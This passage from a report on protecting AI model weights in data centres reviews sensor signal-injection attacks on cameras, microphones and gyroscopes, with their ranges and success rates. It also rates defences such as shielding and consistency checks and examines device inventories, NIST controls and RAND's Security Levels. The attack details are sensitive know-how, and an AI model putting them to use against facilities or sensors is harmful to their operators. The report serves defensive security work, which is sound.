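The team also tested eight surveillance cameras and seven desktop microphones. Stripes appeared across the cameras' pictures while a person walked into the room. Depending on the camera, an object detection program missed the person in 75.5% to 100% of frames, and a face detection program missed the face in 59.7% to 99%. The camera with the lowest miss rates had built-in noise reduction. All seven microphones registered speech that nobody had spoken, and it was clear in six. The researchers suggest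 that shorter analogue wires helped protect the seventh.

The results were about as good with 15 metres of wiring, the longest the team tried, as with half a metre. Neither circuit breakers nor other appliances on the same wiring stopped the interference. For ethical reasons, the researchers used a test bed with its own power supply instead of a live electrical network, so the results do not show how far interference would travel in a large building full of equipment.

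The team also checked the circuit board that ran the sensors and found that its power supply and digital link to the computer were working normally while the analogue reading was false.

Jiang, Ji and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of shielding between ground and signal wires and to small imbalances in the circuits. They recommend shorter analogue wires, more symmetrical circuit boards and a filter on the sensing circuit. They also suggest slightly randomising the timing of measurements, so that an attacker cannot predict it, and adding a circuit that detects unwanted currents. They tested the detection circuit only in simulation and did not try the other measures on the affected devices.

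### Two parts of an attack, two professions

Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*, reviewed more than 80 papers published since 2000. (The two Jiangs are different people.) Their framework divides every attack into two parts. The first is coupling, which brings electromagnetic energy into the circuit. They write it as

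V(t) = V_true(t) + T(V_adv(t))

where V(t) is the voltage that the circuit measures at time t, V_true is what it would have been without interference, and V_adv is the signal that the attacker sends. T describes how much of that signal arrives and in what form. It depends on the distance, the angle and the materials in between, so a metal case generally lets less through than a plastic one.

The second part is sample manipulation, in which the interference changes the number the circuit outputs. That number depends on the measured voltage, a clock that times the measurement and a reference voltage used for comparison. Interference with any of the three can produce a false value. How the software then acts on that value depends on the software's current state.

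The framework also separates attacks that disrupt a sensor from attacks that control it. Disruption requires little knowledge of the target, but making a sensor report a chosen value usually requires knowing its internal timing and having a similar device to study beforehand. Injecting speech is easier because it can begin at any moment.

Each part of an attack falls within a different profession's expertise, which helps explain why the professions misunderstand one another. Coupling is the subject of electromagnetic compatibility (EMC), the engineering of devices so that they don't disturb one another. Most electronic products must pass EMC tests, but these tests address accidental interference. Security researchers study what a false reading does to software. They tend to attack one device after another, and their equipment varies too much between studies for the reported distances to be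 compared. A manufacturer can learn from such a paper that someone else's product failed, but not whether its own would. Jiang, Long and colleagues attribute much of the misalignment between the professions to the lack of a shared model.

They also reject two common beliefs. One is that attacks succeed because the devices have substandard EMC. Ghost Talk gave this belief some support, since most of its consumer devices lacked basic shielding and filters, but later studies found that devices complying with EMC rules were vulnerable too. EMC design balances protection against cost, size and performance, so some parts of a circuit are less protected than others, and a deliberate attacker can look for them.

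The other belief, that the defences listed at the end of attack papers are adequate, is poorly supported. More than 70 attack papers have appeared since Ghost Talk, and most mention standard EMC measures only briefly. The PowerRadio paper fits this pattern, and its recommendations are largely untested. According to the review, academic incentives contribute to the problem, because researchers often regard building and testing a defence as mere technical improvement.

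### Shielding and filters

Shielding encloses a circuit in conductive material that reflects or absorbs radio waves. Foo Kune and colleagues coated a webcam in such material, leaving large holes for the lens, microphone, buttons and stand. Even with these holes, the shield weakened the injected signal by more than 40 decibels, so an attacker would need more than 10,000 times the power for the same effect.

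The 2026 review nevertheless rates the robustness of shielding as low, because an attacker can overcome it with a more powerful transmitter. This rating undervalues shielding for a defender who controls the surroundings. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so a 10,000-fold reduction in power also cuts an attacker's range by a factor of about 100, for example from 2 metres to roughly 2 centimetres. Shielded rooms and racks protect everything inside them in the same way. Shielding is less useful against interference that enters along a wire, and Jiang, Ji and colleagues argue that their method would work even on devices with heavy metal cases.

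Filters remove frequencies that the sensor does not need. Foo Kune's team built a filter that weakened the signal from their webcam attack by more than 40 decibels, about as much as the shield did. Filters had also made the heart devices resistant to high-frequency interference, but they could not block interference in the heart's own frequency range. The review rates filters as low in robustness too, partly because even a short section of connecting wire can leave a well-filtered circuit vulnerable.

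### Differential wiring

Differential wiring uses two conductors and measures the difference between them. If one carries the sensor's signal s plus interference n₁, and the other carries only interference n₂, the result is

(s + n₁) − n₂ = s + (n₁ − n₂)

The interference disappears completely only if it is identical in both conductors. Foo Kune and colleagues found that this design weakened the signal injected into pacemaker wires by 30 decibels, a factor of 1,000 in power. Some interference remained, partly because the two conductors differ in length. PowerRadio depends on similar imbalances, which arise from circuit layout, manufacturing variation and ageing components. Careful design can reduce but not eliminate these imbalances.

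The review rates differential wiring as only moderately robust because researchers have already defeated it in several systems. It rates optical fibre highly, as fibre carries data as light and does not pick up radio waves. However, replacing cables with fibre requires an expensive redesign, and any electrical wiring between the transducer and the fibre remains exposed.

### Consistency checks

A device can also detect interference by comparing its readings with something that an attacker would find hard to falsify in the same way. Foo Kune's team proposed this for pacemakers. Heart muscle cannot contract again immediately after a beat, so a pacemaker could send a small pulse just after it detects a beat. If another beat seems to follow at once, the readings are not trustworthy. The team tested this only on a computer model of the heart.

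*Transduction Shield* (Tu, Tida and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding a dummy circuit that is as sensitive to interference as the real sensor but does not respond to the quantity being measured. Any change in the dummy's output therefore indicates interference, and the system can use that change to correct the real reading. A second ordinary sensor is a weaker safeguard because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, an injected signal can reach all the redundant sensors, which may then give the same false value.

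Dummy circuits are impractical for cameras, which have millions of pixels. But many image sensors already contain pixels that the manufacturer has permanently covered to provide a reference for black. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses these pixels to detect attacks. The scene cannot affect the covered pixels, so unusual variation in their values suggests interference.

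The researchers tested four sensor models. Given one attacked image and one clean one, the check would rank the attacked image as more suspicious 98.0% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model. When the alarm threshold was set so that the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, that rate was between 0.9% and 4.2%. The check also detected weak interference that had barely changed the picture.

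These results come from a laboratory, with the antenna no more than 20 centimetres from the sensor. Most manufacturers do not give users access to the covered pixels, so the researchers imitated these by covering ordinary pixels with opaque material. They also chose each model's threshold to suit the data they had collected, and did not test interference designed to evade the check.

Small error rates add up in continuous video. At 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 2.7% would produce nearly one false alarm every second. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest ignoring isolated alarms, which would help. They also calculate the chance of an attack escaping detection for a full second as

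0.027³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁴⁸

This assumes that each frame is an independent test. But the camera and the interference hardly change from one frame to the next, so an attack that escapes detection once will probably escape it again, and the real chance of escaping detection could be far higher.

The 2026 review rates such checks, which it classes as authentication and verification, as highly robust in its summary table but moderately robust in its text. The moderate rating fits its definitions better, because it reserves the high rating for measures that eliminate the vulnerability, and a check only detects that someone is exploiting it. The system still needs a safe response once a check detects an attack. For a pacemaker, Foo Kune's team proposed pacing at a preset rate without relying on the sensor. A security camera has no equivalent fallback, so when its check raises an alarm, someone has to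 find out what is happening in the room by other means.

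## How well laboratory sensor attacks work outside the laboratory

Researchers who attack a sensor usually choose the device, study an identical one beforehand and decide where to place the sensor and their equipment. Xiao and colleagues warn that these favourable conditions can make an attack look more practical than it is. Their review examines which physical weakness each published attack uses, what an attacker would need to repeat it and whether a false reading would disturb the larger system containing the sensor.

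### Forty-nine conversions

In Xiao and colleagues' terms, ultrasound aimed at a microphone is an out-of-range signal, and laser light aimed at one is a cross-field signal. A signal of the right physical type can also be out-of-range because of its strength, such as light bright enough to drive a camera to its maximum output. Sound is a cross-field signal for a gyroscope, a sensor that measures rotation. It disturbs gyroscopes because their tiny moving parts vibrate strongly at their natural frequency.

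The researchers describe these signals using seven forms of energy: acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical. Each cell in a seven-by-seven grid of these forms represents the conversion of one form into another. A sensor is vulnerable if a chain of conversions leads from the attacker's signal to an electrical one that the sensor turns into a number.

One account describes the Light Commands attack as a chain of three steps. Light warms part of the microphone (optical to thermal), the warmth causes movement (thermal to mechanical), and the microphone converts the movement into a voltage (mechanical to electrical). Cyr and colleagues measured a shorter path, in which near-infrared light on the microphone's chip generates a current directly (optical to electrical). Chains can also carry signals out of a device. The circuit that digitises sound in a voice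 recorder gives off radio waves (electrical to electromagnetic), and a system called DeHiREC uses them to find hidden recorders.

The grid shows which paths exist but not how much each one weakens a signal. The metal in MEMS sensors could in principle pick up radio waves, but ordinary radio interference rarely affects these sensors, probably because their internal parts are only micrometres long. Xiao and colleagues found no published attack that used heat as a cross-field signal, which they attribute to the difficulty of sending heat over a distance or changing a temperature quickly.

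### What an attacker would need

The review scores attacks on how much the attacker must know about the sensor, the longest distance at which the attack worked, and the price and size of the equipment. A higher score means a more practical attack and therefore a greater threat. The scales are coarse, running from 10 centimetres or less to more than 10 metres for distance, from over $10,000 to under $100 for price, and from a fixed installation to a hand-held device for size.

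Ultrasound aimed at microphones scores well on all four points, although equipment with a longer range is less portable. The longest range was about 20 metres. The attack requires no knowledge of the particular microphone, because nearly all microphones are slightly nonlinear. Lasers also have a long range, but keeping a beam on a small target usually requires a fixed mount. The review gives the range of Light Commands as 25 metres, while the original paper gives 110 metres. Both figures fall in the top band, so the score is unaffected.

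Attacks with radio waves are much less practical. The attacker usually has to find out which frequencies affect the particular device, the equipment is often bulky and expensive, and most of the experiments worked only at 10 centimetres or less. Interference sent along a cable requires similar knowledge but can travel more than 10 metres.

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen had noticed the same pattern in 2019. Radio waves should in theory reach farther than light or sound, but in experiments light and sound reached farther. The two researchers also thought the 50-metre estimate in Ghost Talk was optimistic, because another team had needed a far more powerful transmitter to inject voice commands from 4 metres.

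The scores record the best published results, not how often an attack succeeds. They also cover knowledge of the sensor but not of the system around it, which can decide whether an attack works. Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, tried to replicate 12 known attacks on drones and other robotic vehicles, and six failed. The attacks depended on an average of 4.4 conditions in the hardware, software or surroundings, many of which the original papers had not reported. Once the team met these conditions and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 worked.

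Kim and colleagues then checked 30,059 logs from actual users and found that, on average, the conditions for an attack were present in 57% of the configurations. The developers of three popular control programs had nevertheless deployed no countermeasures, and those who replied to the team did not consider the attacks a real threat. The study does not fully refute that view, because its analysis tool feeds false readings to a simulated vehicle. The 57% figure therefore does not measure how easily an attacker could produce those readings. Half of the 12 attacks were also worst-case versions that nobody had carried out physically.

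### Feedback, fusion and perception

Many machines use closed-loop control, which means they act, measure the result and correct themselves. This offers some protection against sensor attacks, because such machines already have to tolerate wind, bumps and noise. According to Xiao and colleagues, flight controllers are immune to most of the rapid oscillations that sound induces in a gyroscope. A controller can also calculate roughly what its last action should have achieved and raise an alarm if a reading is far from that prediction.

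A closed-loop control system responds to false sensor readings as if they were real. A camera stabiliser that receives false motion readings compensates for movement that never happened, which shakes the camera. Small errors can also accumulate. If a gyroscope's reading is off by one degree per second, the calculated heading will be off by 60 degrees after a minute unless another sensor corrects it.

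Sensor fusion combines several sensors' readings into one estimate. With two sensors, a simple version is

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the readings and w₁ and w₂ are weights that add up to 1. The more reliable a sensor appears, the greater its weight. Papers on sensor attacks often recommend fusion because falsifying several sensors at once is difficult. Different models of motion sensor, for instance, usually respond to different frequencies of sound.

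If the weight w₁ is close to 1, the estimate depends almost entirely on the first sensor, so an attacker needs to falsify only that one. Xiao and colleagues describe two studies that found such a dominant sensor. In one, Nashimoto and colleagues falsified a device's calculated tilt by attacking only one of three types of sensor. In the other, Shen and colleagues found that satellite positioning became dominant in self-driving cars whenever the laser scanner and the motion sensors were both uncertain.

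Adding an identical sensor may not help. Many gyroscopes contain a second, identical moving part to cancel out vibration, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that these gyroscopes remain vulnerable to ultrasound. A more promising algorithm in their survey uses the mathematical relationship between a gyroscope's readings and those of a magnetometer, which measures magnetic fields, so that a false reading from one conflicts with the other. This check needs no new hardware.

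In machine perception, a neural network interprets images, sound or other complex data. It can often tolerate limited noise, and an attacker cannot easily predict how it will interpret a distorted signal. However, researchers have used automated searches to find distortions that cause a particular mistake, sometimes without access to the network's internal workings.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that none of these designs protects a system completely. Engineers developed closed-loop control and sensor fusion mainly to cope with accidental faults and disturbances, but an attacker can target the most influential sensor at the worst moment.

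### Progress since 2019

When Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote the first survey of the field, researchers had publicly demonstrated these attacks only in laboratories, often from a few centimetres away. The longest range in their summary table was just under 20 metres. A year later, the bell tower test in Light Commands showed that such an attack could work between buildings.

The theory has also advanced. The 2019 survey traced attacks to five weaknesses, including resonance, poor filtering and poor shielding. The grid of energy conversions connects many of these mechanisms. It also covers information that leaks out of a sensor, which Yu and colleagues pointed out was missing from earlier surveys of signal injection.

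Testing has changed much less. In 2019 the field had no common method for measuring a device's susceptibility, and researchers had tried few of the proposed defences in practice. Xiao and colleagues compare 15 kinds of defence, but find that manufacturers still test sensors mainly with the signals the sensors are meant to measure. Data sheets typically omit responses to cross-field signals. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen expected that some safety-critical devices might one day require certification. Seven years later, Xiao and colleagues were still urging manufacturers to at least acknowledge the vulnerabilities of older sensors in their data sheets.

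### From the laboratory to a server hall

There is no known published test of signal injection against sensors in an operating AI data centre. The closest experiment on data-centre equipment is *AquaSonic* (Sheldon, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which put one server in a submerged metal box to imitate an underwater data centre and played sound at it. The sound made the hard disks vibrate, which interfered with reading and writing.

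In a laboratory tank, a distributed file system automatically dropped the affected machine after 2.4 minutes. A load-balancing program assigned up to 74% of its virtual machines to a server the researchers had targeted. In a lake, data storage speed fell by 61% with the loudspeaker 6.35 metres away, the greatest distance the dock allowed.

These effects reduced the system's availability to users, but no data was stolen. The results also transfer poorly to a hall on land. Sound travels farther in water than in air, and solid-state drives, which have no moving parts, were almost immune. Later work by some of the same researchers remains at the prototype stage. *On Distributed Sensing and Adversarial Localization of Narrowband Acoustic Sources* (Abdullah, Blow and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system that locates the source of such a sound. In open water around a scaled-down floating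 data centre, the system tracked the source to within 2 metres in nine of ten trials.

Two other studies measured signals that leak out of computers and did not inject false readings. Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Some Like It Loud*, worked in a real data centre of the kind where several companies rent space. They investigated whether one tenant could use microphones to infer from fan noise when the others were drawing the most power, so that it could time an overload. The method detected 54% of the opportunities, but about half of its alarms were false. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports measurements from an NVIDIA H200, an AI chip, on equipment that a company provided for research.

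The laboratory results have not been tested directly in a server hall, but there are good reasons to doubt that they apply there. The fans are loud, and street noise spoiled many commands in the DolphinAttack study. Solid walls block light and muffle sound. Most radio attacks worked at a range of a few centimetres, and controlled access keeps outsiders farther away than that. Even a successful injection might achieve nothing, because a hall has no need for voice assistants, and a temperature sensor that reports only to the building's cooling system gives an attacker no route to the weights.

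Physical obstacles only partly prevent these attacks. Noise can drown out sound, but it does not stop light, radio waves or interference in wiring. Some sounds can also be picked out of the noise, as Islam and colleagues did when they used frequency to separate the sound of server fans from the much louder air conditioning. Cables pass through walls, and access controls let insiders in. The equipment itself may also produce the signal. Xiao and colleagues cite work in which a device's loudspeaker played commands to its own microphone.

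The other two objections are stronger because they concern what happens after a false reading. A false temperature could lead the cooling system to let the computers overheat and shut down, but a shutdown does not release any weights. But both objections depend on how the hall is set up. A sensor that supposedly reports only to the building's systems may share a network with others.

Designers cannot list every signal to which a sensor responds, so its stated purpose does not limit its behaviour. Its materials, circuits, packaging and installation can each make it respond to signals it was not meant to detect. System developers told Xiao and colleagues that vibration sensors in certain places on a motherboard gave inaccurate readings because the surrounding system resonated. Some components not sold as sensors can also act as sensors. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite experiments in which indicator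 lights detected light, and loudspeakers and hard disks worked as microphones. At the time, all of these uses required malicious software on the computer.

This reply is a good reason to distrust data sheets, but it does not show that a false sensor reading can release weights. A defender who cannot list every signal that might enter a device can still trace its connections and restrict what they carry. Emanations bypass those connections, so the defender has to measure them separately. Both tasks require inspecting the actual hall, much as Kim and colleagues had to examine how owners had configured their vehicles before estimating how many were vulnerable.

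## The devices in and around an AI server hall

To trace every device's connections, a defender first has to know which devices are there. NVIDIA's DGX GB200, a rack that works as one large computer, is a convenient place to start because NVIDIA's *Hardware* describes it tray by tray. The GB300 followed it, and NVIDIA has since moved another generation, Vera Rubin, into full production, but all three put 72 chips in one rack with much the same layout.

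### The server

The 72 chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of an AI model's computation. They sit in 18 compute trays, each a complete server with four GPUs and two general-purpose processors. Nine more trays contain switches that connect the GPUs to one another.

Every compute tray also contains a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller. Administrators use it to check on the server, restart it or repair its software remotely, even when the main processors are off. It has its own network port. Two of the tray's network cards have management controllers and ports of their own, and each switch tray has a controller too. One rack therefore contains

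18 × 3 + 9 = 63

management controllers. The GPUs could calculate without them, but an operator with thousands of trays would have to send someone to the hall for every fault. NVIDIA still lists a management controller with its own port in the Vera Rubin specification.

The controllers also read the sensors that measure temperature and power use inside the tray. Liquid cools the processors and GPUs, while fans blow air over the rest, including the storage drives and network cards. Lenovo specifies eight fans per compute tray in its GB300 rack, or 144 across all 18 trays.

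Status lights show a technician which unit has a fault. The switch that connects the management controllers in Lenovo's rack has four of these lights, a reset button, a USB socket and a port for a technician's console. Although it appears in the parts list as a switch, it is also a general-purpose computer that runs Linux and has an Intel processor and 8 gigabytes of memory.

Two racks sold under the same model name may hold different devices. According to Lenovo Press, buyers can add network cards in the compute trays' expansion slots.

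### The rack

Power shelves convert the building's alternating current into direct current for the trays. A GB200 rack has eight, each with six power supplies and a capacity of 33 kilowatts. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so any four shelves can run it and the other four are spares. Newer racks use fewer, larger shelves. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists four shelves of 110 kilowatts each.

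Liquid-cooled racks need leak detectors because coolant runs close to live electronics. NVIDIA's *Base Command Manager Integration with Building Management System* describes detectors at three levels. Sensors inside each tray report to the tray's management controller. The rack's pipes have spot sensors and ropes that detect liquid anywhere along their length. More spot sensors and ropes monitor the data centre's other pipes and its cooling distribution units, which pump coolant to the racks.

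The rack-level detectors report to the building management system, the software that monitors and controls a building's cooling, power and other services. The customer provides that system, so different teams can be responsible for two leak sensors in the same rack.

The computers can run without leak detectors, but few operators would take the risk. NVIDIA recommends that when the building management system detects a leak in a rack, the system cut the rack's power and close the coolant valves in both directions. If a leak affects a whole row, the system should cut the power to every rack in it. When a sensor is faulty or raises a false alarm, someone has to go and look.

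These responses only work if the building's equipment and the computers exchange messages. NVIDIA recommends connecting the building management system to Base Command Manager, its software for running a cluster of servers, through a message server that the customer or a contractor provides. It also recommends a firewall and encryption for that server, to keep the building's traffic separate from the computers' traffic. A record kept by the building team or the computing team alone would show only one end of the connection.

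### The room and its visitors

The devices in the rest of the room serve the building and the people in it. Cameras and badge readers record who enters, and an intercom lets someone at a locked door speak to a guard. Smoke detectors set off the fire alarm, and motion detectors set off the intruder alarm. Cooling controls adjust pumps, valves and fans to keep the hall at the right temperature. Different contractors usually install these systems under different budgets. If an AI developer rents the space, the landlord owns many of these systems, and the developer may never see the landlord's records.

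Ownership can be unclear even for computers with direct access to the AI system. Administrators connect to a DGX SuperPOD, NVIDIA's design for a cluster of AI servers, through a gateway computer. NVIDIA classes that gateway as part of the customer's corporate IT rather than part of the cluster.

People also bring devices into the hall. Phones, watches and wireless earphones have no function there, but they contain microphones and radios, and phones also have cameras. Service laptops are harder to exclude because a technician may need one to diagnose a fault. The laptop often belongs to a contractor, who may have connected it to another customer's equipment the day before.

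The table shows typical arrangements, which vary between operators.

| Device | Can the hall run without it? | Usual owner or maintainer | Usual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controllers | In principle, but not at scale | Server team | Server inventory, often under the server's own entry |
| Temperature and power sensors, fans | No | Server team, with the manufacturer | Manufacturer's parts list |
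| Status lights and ports | Lights yes; some ports no | Server team | Manufacturer's specification |
| Power shelves | No | Server team or facilities team | Rack's parts list |
| Leak detectors in trays | Yes, at the risk of damage | Server team | Cluster management software |
| Leak detectors in racks and pipes | Yes, at the risk of damage | Facilities team | Building management system |
| Cooling controls | No | Facilities team or cooling contractor | Building management system |
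| Cameras, badge readers, intercoms, motion detectors | Yes, but without a check on who is inside | Physical security team or landlord | Security system's equipment list |
| Smoke detectors | Technically, but fire rules generally require them | Fire safety contractor or landlord | Fire alarm plans and test log |
| Phones, watches, earphones | Yes | The person carrying them | None, or a visitor log |
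| Service laptops | Yes, until a repair needs one | Contractor or server team | The owner's own inventory |

### Four ways to make an inventory

Purchasing records are the obvious starting point for an inventory. They give the supplier, model, serial number and date of receipt, and cover equipment that nobody has plugged in yet. But a purchase order doesn't list the parts inside each product. An order for one GB200 rack may be a single line, though the rack contains 63 management controllers and 48 power supplies. Some of the parts may come from companies the buyer has no contract with. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), for example, is a datasheet for a component that Flex makes for NVIDIA's rack. Purchasing records also omit devices that employees and contractors bring from home.

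A buyer can use the contract to close part of this gap. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies must draw on and that private companies can adopt. One optional safeguard requires the developer to supply design information, which can include hardware schematics.

Network discovery software finds devices in use, regardless of who bought them, by querying the addresses on a network and recording which devices respond. It misses devices that are switched off during the scan or have no network address, such as a leak-sensing rope wired to a controller. A scan of the servers' main network also does not reach a separate management network. To help with this gap, NVIDIA's *Appendix B* mentions that software on a GB300 server can look up the network address of the server's own management controller.

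Some discovery tools rely on an agent, a small program installed on each device, but NIST warns that many sensors and internet-connected gadgets cannot run one. Discovery can also overcount devices, because one with both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address may appear as two.

Facility management software lists the equipment that a building's staff monitor and service, including much that a network scan would miss. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, Base Command Manager shows two cooling distribution units as working, although the address field for both reads 0.0.0.0, which identifies no particular machine. The software can determine their status from the time of the last data they sent through the message server. A scan based on the listed addresses would find neither unit. The weakness of such software is that it omits any device that nobody has defined. NVIDIA advises administrators to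 define the racks and power circuits that the building management system covers.

Of these methods, only physical inspection can find an unrecorded device with no network connection. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), written with eight other agencies, covers operational technology (OT), the computers and instruments that run physical equipment. It recommends both a physical inspection and a network survey, and notes that owners may have to examine equipment in person to understand what a component does. An inspector cannot see inside a sealed case, however, and opening a compute tray means taking a server out of service. An inspection also covers only a single day, so it can miss phones and laptops brought in at other times.

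The methods miss different devices, so disagreements between them are worth investigating. A network address with no matching purchase record may belong to a laptop that a contractor left behind. A badge reader that appears in the purchase records but not on the floor plan may be in a storeroom, or someone may have installed it without telling the facilities team.

Each inventory entry also has to describe the device. CISA names 14 high-priority details to record, including the manufacturer, model, physical location and role. Five concern network connections and would stay blank for a leak-sensing rope. None covers what a device can sense. Someone could fill in all 14 correctly for a security camera without noting its built-in microphone, although a later reader could look that up from the model number. An inventory for a hall that holds model weights could include a field for sensing and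 signalling functions with little extra effort.

### Component inventory: CM-8

NIST calls each safeguard in its catalogue a control. Control CM-8 requires an organisation to document an inventory of a system's components, and to review and update it. The inventory must reflect the system accurately, list every component exactly once, and be detailed enough for tracking and reporting. It must also include whatever information the organisation considers necessary to hold someone accountable for each component.

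Much of this depends on the interval between reviews and the level of detail, which NIST lets each organisation set. One operator could comply by following Lenovo's *Rack solution components*, which groups a rack's parts under a handful of headings, and another by listing all 63 controllers.

CM-8 also requires organisations to leave out components that they have assigned to another system. This prevents double counting, but a correct inventory of a GPU cluster will omit the cameras above it if they belong to the security system, whose own inventory should list them. A device that nobody has assigned to any system may not appear in any inventory. NIST defines components as information technology assets, so it is debatable whether a smoke detector counts as one.

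Under CM-8(9), an optional addition, the organisation assigns each component to a system and gets an acknowledgement from a designated person or role. NIST reasons that unassigned components may go unmanaged and lack the protection they need. Other additions require the organisation to update the inventory whenever it installs or removes a component, name the people responsible for each one, and automatically detect unauthorised components and respond, for example by cutting off their network access.

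How many of these a company adopts depends on who checks its compliance. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sorts its requirements into classes. According to FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, Classes B, C and D all require the basic inventory. Classes C and D also require updates at installation and removal and automatic detection of unauthorised components, and only Class D requires named individuals. None of the three requires CM-8(9), the addition most relevant to a hall whose devices belong to several teams.

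### Sensor capability: SC-42

SC-42 is the control in NIST's catalogue that deals directly with sensors. Its first part requires an organisation to prohibit the use of devices with specified sensing abilities in specified places, such as phones with cameras in a server hall, or the remote activation of sensors on its own systems, apart from any exceptions it defines, or both. The second part requires the organisation to indicate explicitly to a chosen group of users that a sensor is in use, for example with a light that comes on with a camera.

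Because the first part of the control offers a choice, an organisation can comply by prohibiting only remote activation and still let everyone carry a phone into the hall. NIST notes that organisations may ban phones and digital cameras from areas where they store classified information or hold sensitive conversations, but the control does not require them to.

NIST's explanation also narrows SC-42 by describing it as applying to mobile devices such as phones and tablets, which leaves out the fixed cameras, intercoms and leak detectors that make up most of the sensors in a hall. The risk it describes is that someone could covertly switch on a sensor to learn about people or an organisation. The optional additions set rules on who may receive sensor data, what they may use it for and how to collect less of it. SC-42 does not address sensors that report false data, so an organisation could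 satisfy it without considering any of the injection attacks in the earlier sections.

Cloud providers probably do not need to meet SC-42 for federal approval. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* is meant to identify the classes each control applies to, and FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection* lists none for SC-42. RAND's recommendations to remove devices and sweep for hidden ones go further, as does the draft Security Level 5 standard's ban on microphones and cameras.

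### The Target breach

*A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report compiled from press and expert accounts, traces the breach of Target, a US retail chain, to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania. Attackers sent the contractor infected emails and stole its login for Target's network. People often cite the breach as proof that hackers can get in through the air conditioning, but according to the public record, they got in with the stolen login.

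Fazio Mechanical Services used that login for electronic billing, submitting contracts and managing projects. The company's owner, Ross Fazio, said it did not remotely monitor or control any of Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration. The blogger Dissent reproduced his statement in *Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services* (2014). Ross Fazio had an interest in playing down his company's role, but the Senate staff gave the same account of what the login was for. No source in this report suggests that the attackers used a thermostat, a sensor or a cooling controller.

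The attackers got from the contractor's account to the terminals where customers paid, but how they did so is not publicly known. A former member of Target's security team thought the suppliers' portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. The attackers took the details of 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. The stolen data came to 11 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3's weights.

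The weak point at Target was a supplier's account and the systems that could be reached from it, which a complete list of cooling equipment would not have revealed. In an AI data centre, the company that services the pumps may likewise have one connection to the cooling controls and another for its invoices, and a device inventory might include only the first. Contractors' accounts therefore belong in the records along with their equipment, and each account needs a named owner and a list of the systems it can reach.

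Better records would not have been enough. Target's security software reportedly raised urgent alerts each time the attackers installed the program that sent the data out, but staff did not act on them. Target had also passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before the attackers entered its network.

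## RAND's 2024 benchmark: device bans, insiders and output limits

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights makes detailed recommendations on which devices may stay near the weights and how much data may leave. The recommendations are arranged in five Security Levels, and the rules for devices become stricter as the assumed attacker becomes more capable.

### From interviews to levels

The researchers interviewed 32 people (31 according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff of frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two were specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published cases, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach and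 remove weights, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins.

RAND listed an attack vector if its researchers found a real case of it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public. Signal injection is not one of the 38 vectors. The closest technique RAND mentions is using a laser to make a chip misbehave, which it includes among the ways to defeat protective hardware. The device rules therefore address hidden devices, eavesdropping and leaks, and any protection they give against false readings is a side effect.

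The researchers also defined five classes of attacker. The first is roughly one person with limited expertise, a few days and up to $1,000. The third is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and includes insiders. The fifth is 1,000 specialists with years to spend, up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. Experts rated how likely each class was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company, from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (over 80%). Each Security Level is a set of defences meant to stop the class with the same number. A defence against a vector generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector.

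This method makes the levels sensitive to disagreement. Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about side channels, physical access, supply chains and recruitment. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are the researchers' judgement of where opinion centred. If a score changes from 1 to 2 for one class of attacker, a costly defence can move down a level and apply to many more companies.

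The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND therefore offers the levels as a way to compare a company's defences with expert expectations, not as a certification standard.

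### Device rules from SL2 to SL5

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. At SL2, the security team must be able to see and track every device on the network, and guards must keep unauthorised people out of the data centre.

SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, is the first level that includes searches. Staff frequently sweep the premises for intruders (every hour, for example) and regularly search meticulously for unauthorised devices (every month, for example). Any device that joins the company's network must comply with its security policies, and RAND explicitly includes printers, keyboards and thermostats. The company monitors these devices constantly, and none may hold passwords or keys it does not need, so an intruder who takes over a thermostat gains no credentials for anything else. The rule applies only to devices that join the network,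 so it does not cover a leak detector wired only to its own controller.

SL3 also extends supply chain security to "the air conditioners". To support such measures, RAND lists the Target breach as an attack through the company's heating and cooling system, but the attackers got in with a contractor's stolen login.

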